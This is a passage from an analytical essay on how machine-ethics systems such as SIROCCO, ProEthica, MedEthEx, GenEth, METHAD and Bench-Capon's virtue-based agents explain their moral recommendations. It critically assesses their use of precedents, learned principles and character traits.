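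In one of McLaren's examples, tenants sue their landlord over defects in their building. The landlord's lawyer hires an engineer, who discovers structural faults that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer tells him to keep this confidential, and he does. SIROCCO's output lists provisions on protecting the public, acting as a client's faithful agent and keeping information confidential. It suggests that public safety may override loyalty to the client, and it refers the user to an earlier opinion in which the board resolved the same conflict. The user then decides whether the engineer acted ethically.

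McLaren evaluated SIROCCO against the board's citations, which required no panel of graders. The evaluation compared the program with a version that lacked the links between principles and facts, and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. SIROCCO predicted which provisions and past cases were relevant better than either. This is good evidence that the links contain useful information, although the scoring gives no credit for finding a relevant opinion that the board overlooked. The test also measured only relevance, and an engineer who receives the right opinion still has to work out what it implies for the new case.

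### A network that learns from cases but cannot cite them

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO store their cases in a form that people can examine. The philosopher Marcello Guarini instead trained a small neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing them to die, together with a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence. Each description was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. After training, the network gave plausible answers for cases it had not seen, although nobody had given it a principle.

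*Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) discusses this work as a contribution to the debate between principle-based and case-based approaches to moral reasoning. Particularists, who favour cases, hold that people can judge well without general principles. The network gives this view some support, since it classified new cases without using a stated rule. But it does not show why a killing was unacceptable, because it outputs only the classification and retains the training cases only as small adjustments to many numerical connections. Guarini concluded that principles are still needed, because an agent should be able to question and revise the verdicts it was first taught, and he doubted that it could do so without them.

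Dyoub and colleagues group case-based reasoning with learning from examples, as opposed to programmed principles. This grouping hides a difference that matters for explanation. SIROCCO can show which stored opinions led to its suggestions, but Guarini's network cannot show anything comparable. A developer could make the network appear to reason from cases by displaying the most similar training case beside each answer, but this would not show that the case had any particular influence on the answer.

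### Objections to explaining by precedent

A system may cite a precedent that played no part in its decision. This cannot happen with a program that finds the closest case and copies its verdict. For other systems, a tester can reverse the verdict in the cited case and run the decision again. If the answer stays the same each time the tester tries this with different precedents, the cited cases probably do not influence the system's decisions. Deleting the cited case is a less reliable test, since the next closest one may have the same verdict.

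A harder problem is that two situations can be alike in countless ways, but a program can compare only the features that somebody recorded. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient understood the risks but not whether relatives pressured them. The program will match the woman whose daughter is pressing her with the patient who refused on religious grounds, and recommend that staff accept her refusal. Its explanation will be faithful, because the recorded resemblance did produce the recommendation, but it will omit the daughter's pressure, which is the most important fact about the woman's case. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* raises the general problem that a machine must turn raw facts about the world into morally relevant ones before any method of moral reasoning can begin.

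Casuists can reply that comparing cases is itself one of the ways to discover which features matter, as it is in Strong's procedure. A nurse who reads about the religious patient may well notice that nobody was pressing her. People can add a new consideration when they see the need for it, but a program with a fixed vocabulary can't. It depends on someone reading the precedent closely enough to spot what the vocabulary leaves out. McLaren and Ashley did test how sensitive SIROCCO's retrieval was to small variations in how people described a case. Such a test can reveal inconsistent descriptions, but not a feature that the language has no words for.

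Pascal's complaint also applies to machines, because a large enough collection will often contain precedents on both sides. A system that showed only the favourable one could make almost any decision look settled. Truth-Teller gives both arguments, which is more honest and would be familiar to lawyers. But a system that has to act must choose between the precedents, and it should then explain how it chose. If it chooses by the number of shared features, the user should know that, because a single difference may outweigh a dozen similarities.

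A resemblance between cases also gives a reason only when combined with a value. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) describes the standard philosophical view that a reason for action combines a belief with a pro-attitude, such as a desire or a judgment that something is good. The judgment that one patient is like another is only a belief. It becomes a reason to accept her refusal if the earlier opinion also states what the staff were trying to protect, such as a patient's right to make her own decisions. Precedents therefore seem to explain best when they come with principles, as the NSPE board's opinions do.

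Finally, old cases reflect the prejudices of their time. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, nearly nine in ten said that they did not usually tell patients they had cancer. By the end of the 1970s, a similar survey found that almost all doctors told them. A program that compared new patients with respected cases from 1961 would have learned to deceive them, and could have cited many of those cases as justification. Christopher Santos-Lang, who disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about neural networks, objected that the norms of any age must be allowed to change.

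Defenders of precedent can answer that courts overrule earlier decisions, and that people can at least see how old a cited case is. Reviewers could find the 1961 cases and remove them, but would struggle to locate the same influence inside a trained network. However, they would first have to suspect a problem, and the explanations will give them no reason to if every case in the collection supports the same judgment.

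### Case collections for language models

Language models have revived interest in precedent because they can read cases written in ordinary prose. *Case Repositories* (2023), by Kevin Feng and colleagues, proposed using a collection of cases to guide these models, alongside a written list of principles. Each case would be a question that someone might ask an AI system in a particular field. Experts would identify the main ways such questions differ, a language model would generate variations, and members of the public would judge which responses are appropriate and help improve the cases. The collection could then supply precedents for acceptable behaviour.

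This answers part of the objection about features, since experts choose the relevant dimensions while looking at actual questions, and the variations can reveal which details change people's minds. It also settles that the public supplies the moral judgments, although members of the public may disagree with each other. It doesn't guarantee faithful explanations, because a language model that has just read a precedent might have given the same answer without it.

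The most direct descendant of SIROCCO is ProEthica, which Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber developed at Drexel University to help professional ethics committees. Rauch's *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* observes that many approaches to AI ethics ignore the codes and earlier decisions that guide professionals. ProEthica starts from those codes and decisions. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) describe how a language model breaks each case into nine components: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. A formal vocabulary defines each component, and the model's output has to fit the definitions.

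Rauch and Weber demonstrate the system on an NSPE opinion about an engineer's use of AI. In three passes, the model extracts more than 130 items, including the facts that the engineer lacks competence in AI and uses it without verification. A person reviews the items after each pass. Here, the user edited several definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted a causal link. The system then identifies two tensions between principles and two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the work. It also lists five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and compares the case with 23 similar precedents.

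The human review lets users add a category when a case needs one, an important difference from SIROCCO's fixed language. It also makes the explanation depend partly on the reviewer. A reviewer who overlooks family pressure in a medical case will approve a description without it, and a list of more than 130 items is easy to approve too quickly.

Many current systems find similar texts by converting them to lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how close the numbers are. Rauch and Weber (2027) object in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* that the resulting score does not show which aspects of two cases are related. ProEthica makes a separate embedding for each component of a case. A committee can therefore see, for example, that two cases involve the same principles but the engineers acted differently, which is the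 kind of difference it would need to distinguish a precedent.

In a test on 119 cases, ProEthica's methods recovered the board's cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than embeddings of whole sections of text. But random selection is a weak baseline, because if an opinion cites three of the other 118 cases, a random pick will be right about 2.5 per cent of the time, and eight times that is only about 20 per cent. A committee would be unwise to assume that the system had found every relevant opinion, or the one that counted against its conclusion.

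Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, also reports that evaluators with engineering training found each of the system's five views of a case helpful for analysing it. This is encouraging for a tool meant to support deliberation, but people can find an analysis helpful without making better decisions, and the ratings can't show whether the evaluators would have noticed a misleading precedent.

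## Moral principles learned from agreed cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, start with a few cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. A program then infers a general principle that fits all of these cases and applies it to new ones. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO instead compare each new case directly with the old ones.

The Andersons want to fill a gap in Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which leaves people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) object that this lets people rationalise whatever they want to do, since they can always claim that the duty supporting it is the most important. Their remedy borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought people should go back and forth between general principles and judgments about cases, adjusting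 both until they fit together.

### How the program infers a principle

The Andersons use inductive logic programming, which learns if-then rules from positive and negative examples. Their rule has the form "action A is preferable to action B if...". Each agreed case supplies a positive example, which lists the right action before the wrong one, and a negative example, which swaps them. The rule should be true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones.

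GenEth, the Andersons' later program, starts with a rule that is true of every pair of actions. It tightens the rule's conditions until no negative example satisfies them. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative set of conditions, called a clause, and tightens that too. It stops when every positive example satisfies at least one clause and no negative example satisfies any.

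### The refused treatment in numbers

MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues describe in their 2006 article, advises health workers on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program needs a score for each action on three duties:

- **Avoiding harm** runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
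- **Doing good** runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, depending on how much the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life.
- **Respecting autonomy** is −1 for trying again. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't. A fully autonomous refusal rests on sufficient understanding and is free of outside pressure, pain and irrational fear.

In one training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The ethicists say the refusal should be accepted. Accepting it scores −2, −2 and +2 on the three duties, while trying again to change his mind scores +2, +2 and −1. Subtracting the second set from the first gives −4, −4 and +3. The program learned one clause from each of four such cases.

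| Agreed case | Right action | Differences (harm, good, autonomy) | Minimum differences in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic | Accept | −4, −4, +3 | −4, −4, +3 |
| Refusal of mild symptom relief because of false rumours | Accept | 0, −2, +2 | −1, −3, −1 |
| Refusal of chemotherapy by a man who denies that he has cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 | +1, −4, −2 |
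| Refusal of surgery for a facial growth by a man whose doctor thinks he is depressed | Try again | 0, +4, −2 | −4, +3, −2 |

One action is preferable to another if its differences meet all three minimums in at least one clause. A minimum of −4 is always met, because −4 is the lowest possible difference.

Take the woman who understands the risks but refuses because her daughter is pressing her. Suppose the treatment is a blood thinner that would probably prevent a stroke but wouldn't make her feel any better. Trying again scores +2 on harm, 0 on doing good and −1 on autonomy, and accepting scores −2, 0 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are +4, 0 and −2. These satisfy the clause from the cancer case, which requires at least +1 on harm and at least −2 on autonomy and sets no condition on doing good. The differences in favour of accepting are −4, 0 and +2, which satisfy no clause.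 MedEthEx would therefore recommend trying again.

If the daughter stopped pressuring the woman, and the woman still refused for her own reasons, accepting the refusal would score +2 on autonomy. The differences in favour of accepting would become −4, 0 and +3. These satisfy the clause from the antibiotic case, so the recommendation would change to accepting.

In Anderson and colleagues' summary of the principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any harm or to the loss of a large benefit.

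The training cases rule out giving each duty a weight and adding up the results. Let the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy be *h*, *g* and *a*. The cancer case requires 2*h* + 2*g* > 2*a*, so *h* + *g* must be greater than *a*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), so 3*a* must also be greater than 4*a*. This is possible only if *a* is negative, which would make respect for autonomy count against an action.

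### What four training cases show

The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy. MedEthEx learned a principle from only four of them, with their reversed versions, that gives the right answer in the other 14. Anderson and colleagues took the right answers from the work of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the ethicist on their team.

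This is less impressive than it sounds, because common sense can extend the four answers to most of the other 14 combinations. If staff should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, they should also accept one with less at stake. That settles eight combinations. Similar reasoning from the rumour and cancer cases settles four more, leaving two in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life.

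The woman refusing the blood thinner is in one of those two. The man with cancer stood to lose some benefit as well as suffer harm, but the program dropped benefit from his clause because it could rule out every negative example without it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would fit the cases equally well, and that their program tends to restrict as few duties as possible. A more cautious program could have kept a requirement of some benefit and given no verdict on the woman. The recommendation to try again seems sensible, but it comes partly from the program's tendency to produce short rules.

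The principle also fails outside the original dilemma. Suppose a patient has no preference between a treatment that would prevent some harm and one that would greatly improve her quality of life. The differences in favour of preventing harm are +2, −4 and 0, which satisfy the clause from the cancer case. The differences in favour of improving her life are −2, +4 and 0, which satisfy the clause from the facial growth case. Each treatment therefore counts as preferable to the other. This conflict never arises among the 18 combinations because avoiding harm and doing good never favour different options there. Anderson and colleagues planned to test the principle on other dilemmas involving the same duties and expected to refine it as new cases came up.

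### GenEth: learning which features matter

MedEthEx's designers chose the three duties in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a more general program with no fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features, estimates how strongly each is present and states which action is right. GenEth infers from this whether there is a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

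The program also helps the ethicist notice omissions. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction. Suppose she is deciding when a car should take control from its driver, and has recorded only speeding and the driver's autonomy as features. She thinks the car should take over from someone speeding for no good reason, but not from someone rushing a passenger to hospital. Both cases have the same recorded features, so she has to add another, such as preventing harm to people, or use a finer scale for an existing one.

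This partly answers the objection that a program with a fixed vocabulary cannot recognize a new consideration. But the program detects a gap only when cases that look the same receive different verdicts. If nobody enters a case in which family pressure changes the verdict, GenEth will not prompt the user about it.

The dialogue can also help when ethicists disagree, even if it doesn't settle the argument. According to Anderson and Anderson, the dialogue shows whether the ethicists see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

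GenEth learned a principle for the car from six cases. One clause makes an action preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative does, and another makes an action preferable if it better prevents imminent harm to people. Neither clause has any other condition. If a driver swerves across the line to avoid a child, and steering the car back into its lane would hit the child, the lane clause supports taking control and the harm clause supports leaving the driver alone, so the principle treats the two actions as equally good.

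Anderson and Anderson warn that six cases can't cover everything such a system might meet. A developer can find this fault just by reading the principle, because it is explicit. The developer can also see how the fault arose by tracing the lane clause to its source, a case in which a driver was drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against someone's safety, so the developer can add one that does.

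### Comparison with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares a machine's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched the program's. On every question, at least three of the five agreed with the program.

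One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Anderson and Anderson do not report how they chose the other four. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two actions.

About 60 per cent of the questions came from the cases used to train the program, which had learned to reproduce those answers. Outside ethicists' agreement on these questions suggests that the original consensus was genuine, but it is little evidence of whether the program can handle new cases. Only the remaining 40 per cent test that, and the total of 123 includes both kinds of question.

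The ethicists disagreed most about cases where patients refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that a machine would be less likely to act in such a sensitive area anyway. But they had chosen medical ethics for MedEthEx partly because they thought experts agreed more there than in the rest of applied ethics.

Anderson and Anderson also think agreement would rise if they reworded the questions to make the relevant features clearer. It probably would, but the rewording would also make an important part of the task easier. Someone deciding about a real patient must first work out which features are present.

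The test also compared only verdicts. It didn't measure whether anyone understood the program's reasons, or whether those reasons matched the ethicists' own.

### The eldercare robot

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, call their general method case-supported principle-based behaviour. A system using it scores its available actions on each duty, ranks them with the learned principle and performs one of the highest-ranked. As circumstances change, it scores and ranks them again.

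The Andersons had already built a prototype using Nao, a small humanoid robot, which reminded people to take their medication. An overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the medicine's greatest benefit and how long that benefit would take to wear off. The robot used this information to adjust the scores as time passed. The Andersons believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

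In an imagined scenario, the robot EthEl works in a home for elderly people. It reminds a resident to take medicine that will make him more comfortable, but he is busy talking and says he will take it later. The robot accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later, a doctor's instructions indicate that he will soon be in considerable pain without the medicine. When he ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse. The principle therefore makes the robot seek help as well as avoid doing harm.

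In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (2017), Anderson, Anderson and Berenz describe a later Nao robot that builds its table of actions and duty scores from what it perceives. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) covers both simulated and physical versions.

The principle alone is not enough to explain the robot's behaviour. If an overseer enters eight hours instead of four, the robot may call the nurse too late even though it applies the principle correctly. The nurse would need to see the overseer's figures to find the mistake.

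### What a clause and its cases can explain

The Andersons claim that the system can report which clause of the principle made one action preferable to another, because the principle is explicit. They also claim that it can support the action by analogy, citing the particular cases from which that clause came.

The first claim is well founded. The clause and the scores determine the choice, so reporting them explains it faithfully, as HERA's reasons do. The woman's nurse could learn that the system recommends trying again because the treatment would prevent harm and the refusal is not fully autonomous. The nurse could also work out that the recommendation would change if the daughter's pressure stopped.

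Tracing the clause to the case behind it would add little. The nurse would find a man who refused chemotherapy because he had convinced himself that he didn't have cancer, whereas the woman is under pressure from her daughter and isn't in denial. The cases are similar only because MedEthEx gives the same score to every refusal that is less than fully autonomous, whether the cause is a delusion, a false rumour or pressure from a relative. A nurse might well want to explain the facts to the man again, but speak to the woman without her daughter in the room.

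The case also explains only part of the clause's origin. The negative examples and the program's preference for short rules determined how broadly the clause applies, which is why it covers a treatment with no effect on the woman's quality of life. A complete explanation for the nurse would include the fact that none of the four training cases combined harm with no loss of benefit.

Even a perfect trace shows only where a clause came from, not whether it is right. If the ethicists were wrong about the man with cancer, the program learned their mistake and will cite his case to support it. Someone who questions the clause can still see which judgment to challenge and read the ethicists' reasons for it.

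The scores deserve as much scrutiny as the verdicts. In the training data, the man with cancer will die some months sooner without chemotherapy, which counts as "some harm", while the man with the infection will die without the antibiotic, which counts as severe harm. The difference may be reasonable, since the cancer is incurable, but it is a moral judgment about how bad an earlier death is. The autonomy score is also open to dispute. If one nurse regards the daughter's pressure as coercion and another regards it as ordinary family advice, they would get opposite recommendations from the same principle. MedEthEx asks users questions to help them choose the scores, but those questions also come from ethicists.

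Requiring agreement limits the method further. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists lack a consensus. They expect this to leave plenty of useful work, because they think people agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat each other. The precaution is sensible, but it excludes many of the decisions that people most want explained. It is also hard to enforce, since a clause learned from uncontroversial cases may apply to a controversial one without any sign that ethicists disagree about it.

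### METHAD: agreed cases stored as weights

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, an adviser designed for a much wider range of medical dilemmas than MedEthEx. They point out that MedEthEx dealt with one of the less controversial problems, since the law already gives competent patients the right to refuse treatment. METHAD also covers children's treatment, futile treatment, abortion and the withdrawal of life support, among other subjects. It leaves out justice because theories of fair distribution differ too much.

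Users of METHAD answer 20 questions about a case, such as how likely a treatment is to prolong life and whether the patient is able to make the decision. METHAD stores what it has learned in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for something people can name, such as the patient's age or the principle of autonomy. The 54 connections between its 21 nodes have positive or negative weights. Each node adds up the weighted values it receives, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on. This repeats until the values settle. The final output ranges from 0, strongly against the treatment, to 1, strongly in favour.

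The weights come from a genetic algorithm, which starts with random guesses, keeps and combines the best ones, and makes occasional random changes. Meier and colleagues collected 69 cases, mostly from textbooks, and their ethics team supplied an answer where the book had none. IEAI, the Munich institute that funded the work, says on its *METHAD* project page that there is a common understanding of which resolutions of the test cases are permissible, so METHAD depends on agreement too. METHAD matched the expected answer in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the cases held back for testing. The 75 per cent is a stricter measure of learning than GenEth's 88 per cent, which included training cases.

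Meier and colleagues preferred a network to rules because rules treat every statement as either true or false, and would become long and convoluted once many factors interact. However, a network's recommendations have a less definite explanation. Developers can check whether a connection has the sign and strength that ethicists would expect, and METHAD can plot how its output changes as the calculation proceeds. But training adjusts all the weights to fit all the cases together, so nobody can trace a recommendation to a single case, which is possible with GenEth. Meier and colleagues accept that the process will be harder to follow than a good discussion among clinical ethicists.

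The plots can also be misread. When a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment, METHAD's output first rises sharply and then falls to a recommendation against treatment. Meier and colleagues describe this as calculating the medical benefits and then taking the refusal into account. But the order depends on how values spread through the network, so it may not correspond to any order of importance among the reasons, even though the plot resembles a person thinking the matter over.

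Early versions of METHAD recommended treating competent patients against their will far more strongly than the ethicists did, with outputs 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many training cases, a large benefit with few side effects meant that treatment should go ahead, and the algorithm had difficulty learning that a refusal can override these considerations. A simple weighted sum cannot fit MedEthEx's training cases for the same reason, although METHAD's network is more flexible than a weighted sum.

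Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive. METHAD then gave the expected answer in 92 per cent of the refusal cases held back for testing. The researchers do not intend anyone to use it unsupervised in the foreseeable future. A nurse can read MedEthEx's clauses and see that it will always accept a refusal scored as fully autonomous. To find out whether METHAD will do the same, she would have to test it case by case.

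## Virtues and moral exemplars as explanations

People often explain what someone did by citing the person's character rather than a rule or a precedent. If a nurse admits to a patient that she made a mistake with his medicine, he may say she told him because she is honest. If designers built a machine around traits like honesty, perhaps people could explain its choices the same way.

### The argument from character

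The argument has three premises. First, people already explain behaviour by character, so a machine with character traits could explain its choices in familiar terms. Second, knowing someone's traits helps predict their behaviour across situations. If a nurse is honest, a patient can expect a straight answer next week about his test results, which he couldn't predict from a rule that nurses must report medication errors. Third, a moral exemplar gives people a concrete model, so someone unsure what honesty requires of a machine can picture what the honest nurse would do.

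In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) support the first two premises by citing the philosopher Mark Alfano, who tried to identify the core claims of virtue ethics. On his account, someone who has a virtue will normally keep it and will respond to the reasons relevant to it in most contexts. Citing the virtue sometimes helps explain what she does. It also supports predictions, which are nearly certain if she has the virtue to a high degree and weak otherwise. Govindarajulu and colleagues infer that virtuous robots might be easier to understand than robots that follow duties or calculate consequences. They offer this only as an initial motivation and don't recommend virtue ethics over its rivals.

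Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, compares agents built on each of the three families of moral theory and concludes that the virtue-based one "is most able to offer understandable defences" of actions that turn out badly.

Other authors recommend virtue for different reasons. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) favor it because Aristotle's account of learning through practice fits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They also expect people to accept virtuous machines more readily, and they think that imitating exemplars could align a machine's values with human ones. They add that a temperate machine would have no desire to improve itself without limit. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) lists four attractions: the focus on character, learning from experience, the fit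 with neural networks, and the close connection between moral and general abilities. He does not list explainability, and he regards the opacity of neural networks as a critical problem for his own design.

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) argue almost the reverse in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*. Because a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, the researchers want to be able to interpret the decisions of any machine they train to be virtuous. On this view, a virtuous machine's decisions still need explaining, and other techniques have to provide the explanation.

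The premise about prediction can be challenged even for people. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk, and arranged for them to pass a man slumped in a doorway. About one in ten of the students who thought they were late stopped to help, compared with nearly two-thirds of those with time to spare. Philosophers such as John Doris have used results like this to argue that circumstances predict conduct much better than character does. The objection may apply less to machines, since a designer can make a robot respond to someone in need whether or not it is behind schedule. But somebody still has to check that the robot does this, because calling it compassionate doesn't show that it does.

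### Reasons that are hard to state

Berberich and Diepold are enthusiastic about virtuous machines but hold that virtue makes explanation harder. A deontologist can point to the duty she followed, and a consequentialist can explain why her action had the best results. A virtuous agent also has reasons, but they are hard to codify, and a virtue-based machine would have to show how experience had formed the virtues behind its action. Explanation is even harder if the machine learned its virtues with a neural network, because it is almost impossible to extract reasons that people would understand from the network's many numerical weights.

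Berberich and Diepold call this the most pressing challenge for their approach. They argue that an agent that cannot give reasons cannot take responsibility, and that people harmed by a machine have a right to an explanation. They cite the European Union's data protection regulation, although its rules on automated decisions cover fewer cases than Berberich and Diepold suggest.

One of their examples, about justice, helps show what "hard to codify" means. In their view, justice lies between lawlessness and blind obedience, so a self-driving car that is still waiting at a red light after three hours has not acted virtuously. Suppose the car drives on after ten minutes. It can't cite a rule that ten minutes is long enough, because there isn't one. But it may still have a good reason, namely that the light was stuck and the road was clear. People often give reasons like this without being able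 to state a general rule. So even if virtue is hard to codify, people can still explain a particular choice, but they have no rule for checking the next one.

The demand for a history of the machine's virtues also seems excessive. The nurse's upbringing may explain why she is honest, but the patient doesn't need to hear about it to understand that she told him because he had a right to know.

The point about neural networks is much harder to answer, because a network can obscure the reasons for the particular choice as well as what happened before it. Berberich and Diepold describe an elderly woman getting on a bus that has no free seats. For the other passengers, the main moral task is to notice that she needs a seat. A machine could learn what to notice from examples of where people direct their attention, but they concede that it could hardly give reasons for the result. A robot that failed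 to make room for the woman might never have classified the situation as a moral one, and would then have no moral reasons to report.

### "Because it is kind"

Critics can also object that trait explanations are empty. In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to send people to sleep. "It acted kindly because it is kind" seems equally empty. Stenseke is open to this objection when he writes that an artificial lifeguard rescues someone from drowning because it is courageous, not because it has consciously deliberated about its options. If the rescue is the only evidence of courage, calling the lifeguard courageous only redescribes the rescue.

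A trait explanation is somewhat informative if there is separate evidence for the trait. If the lifeguard has often gone into rough water, explaining today's rescue by its courage rules out some other explanations, such as that it went in only because the sea was calm. It also suggests what the lifeguard will do for the next swimmer.

Even then, the trait is not the agent's reason for acting. Honest people usually tell the truth because somebody asked, or because somebody would be harmed by not knowing, rather than because they are honest.

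Alfano's conditions suggest how to connect the trait with the reason, since he describes a virtue as sensitive to certain reasons. Suppose a care system accepts a patient's refusal of treatment, and its developers say it did so out of respect. This should mean that the system reliably responds to patients' informed and independent wishes, and that this patient had such a wish. A tester could check this by giving the system the case of the woman whose daughter is pressing her to refuse and seeing whether its recommendation changes. For the explanation to be faithful, some part of the system must play the role of the trait by making the system respond to the same reason in different cases. Whether such a part exists depends on how the designers built the system.

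### An ant, a grasshopper and a ranking of needs

Bench-Capon bases his scenario on Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent can work or play. Work produces enough food for the winter and a surplus. An agent that played has no food when winter comes and must ask a worker for some. The worker can give away its surplus or use it for a feast, and if it refuses to share, the other agent dies. The ant refuses. The parable of the prodigal son fits the same model, but there the father agrees to give.

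To define the virtues, Bench-Capon borrows the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Food is at level 1, the most basic, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and, at level 5, self-fulfilment. A communal feast serves level 3 needs, and playing alone serves level 5 needs, or level 4 at best. A trait is a way of ordering one's own needs and other people's:

- A selfish agent puts its own need above someone else's more basic need.
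- An altruistic agent puts someone else's more basic need above its own less basic one.
- A sacrificial agent puts someone else's need above its own more basic need.

Selfishness is a vice, altruism is a virtue, and sacrifice goes beyond what morality requires. Bench-Capon thinks it is normal for agents to put themselves first when two needs are at the same level.

The agent chooses by value-based argumentation. It uses its model of the situation to construct arguments for and against each action, and links each argument to the value the action would promote or damage. Arguments for incompatible actions attack each other. An attack fails if the agent ranks the value behind the attacked argument above the value behind the attacking argument. The agent acts on the arguments that survive.

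In winter the ant has an argument for feasting, which would serve its own level 3 needs, and an argument for giving, which would serve the grasshopper's level 1 need. An altruistic ant ranks the grasshopper's need higher, so the attack on giving fails, the attack on feasting succeeds, and the ant hands over the food. A selfish ranking reverses the result. Either ant could truthfully report which arguments it considered, which one succeeded, and which preference decided the outcome.

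Bench-Capon adds the virtue of justice for the case where the ant knows that the grasshopper chose to play all summer. Justice calls for punishing such conduct, because simulations suggest that norms collapse when nobody enforces them. He admits that death is a rather draconian punishment and thinks some tolerance of a first offence might be better. If the grasshopper had played under an agreement to take turns, the ant would owe it the food because of that promise.

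An ant that ranks justice above the grasshopper's life, and the grasshopper's life above its own feast, would refuse to share, just as a selfish ant would. A tester can tell the two apart by removing the reason for punishment, for example by changing the story so that the grasshopper was ill all summer. The just ant would then give away its food, but the selfish ant would still feast. "I refused because you chose not to work" would be a faithful explanation of the just ant's refusal, but at best a justification of the selfish ant's.

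This supports the premise about prediction well. Anyone who knows an agent is altruistic in Bench-Capon's sense can predict what it will do whenever its own need conflicts with someone else's more basic one, even if the conflict isn't about food.

But the prediction also requires knowing how the designer classified the needs. If the feast counted as food, it would be at level 1, and the ant could keep it without being selfish. Bench-Capon uses Maslow's list as an illustration and doesn't defend its details, but those details could matter a great deal in a hospital. Maslow put independence at level 4, so a care system that always served the more basic need first would rank a patient's survival above her freedom to refuse a blood transfusion. Yet Bench-Capon remarks that no one thought the worse of Achilles for choosing glory and an early death over a long, obscure life.

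### Whether virtue deserves the credit

Bench-Capon supports his claim about explanation by comparing the excuses that different agents could offer. A rule-following agent can only say that it obeyed its rules, and people would not accept that excuse from a driver who hit a pedestrian rather than swerve onto the wrong side of the road. An agent that maximises utility would have to present its model of the situation, its scoring function and its search method. The virtue-based agent can cite its preferences, which people already use to judge excuses. In one of his examples, a chess program settles for a draw although its team needs a win. In a consequentialist program, a complicated formula might obscure the preference responsible. In the virtue-based agent, it would appear as a preference for the program's own record over the good of the team, which people would recognise as selfish.

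The stored arguments also help distinguish moral faults from factual mistakes. Suppose the grasshopper threatens the ant with a gun. The ant thinks the grasshopper is bluffing, so it leaves the threat out of its arguments, refuses to share and gets shot. Bench-Capon would call this ant foolish, but not unethical. An investigator who could see the arguments would know to examine how the ant forms its beliefs rather than change how it ranks its values.

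However, these advantages come from explicit arguments and an explicit ranking, neither of which is unique to virtue ethics. The rule-following agent in the comparison is unusually uninformative because its designers delete the forbidden actions from its options, so it has no record of the rules it is following. Bench-Capon acknowledges that designers can add explanations to rule-based agents by linking their norms to formal argumentation. HERA already reports reasons drawn from its explicit principles. A designer could also get equally explicit explanations by using value-based argumentation with a ranking of duties.

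Virtue terms provide a way to sum up a ranking. Bench-Capon expects people to understand them better than "I obeyed my rules" or "I maximised my expected utility". This is plausible, but he reports no test with users. The agent does not use these terms, since in his account the virtues belong to the designers, who choose a ranking they consider virtuous. "It gave away the food because it is altruistic" is a fair summary of that ranking, but giving the agent's actual reason requires spelling the ranking out.

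### Learning honesty from an honest seller

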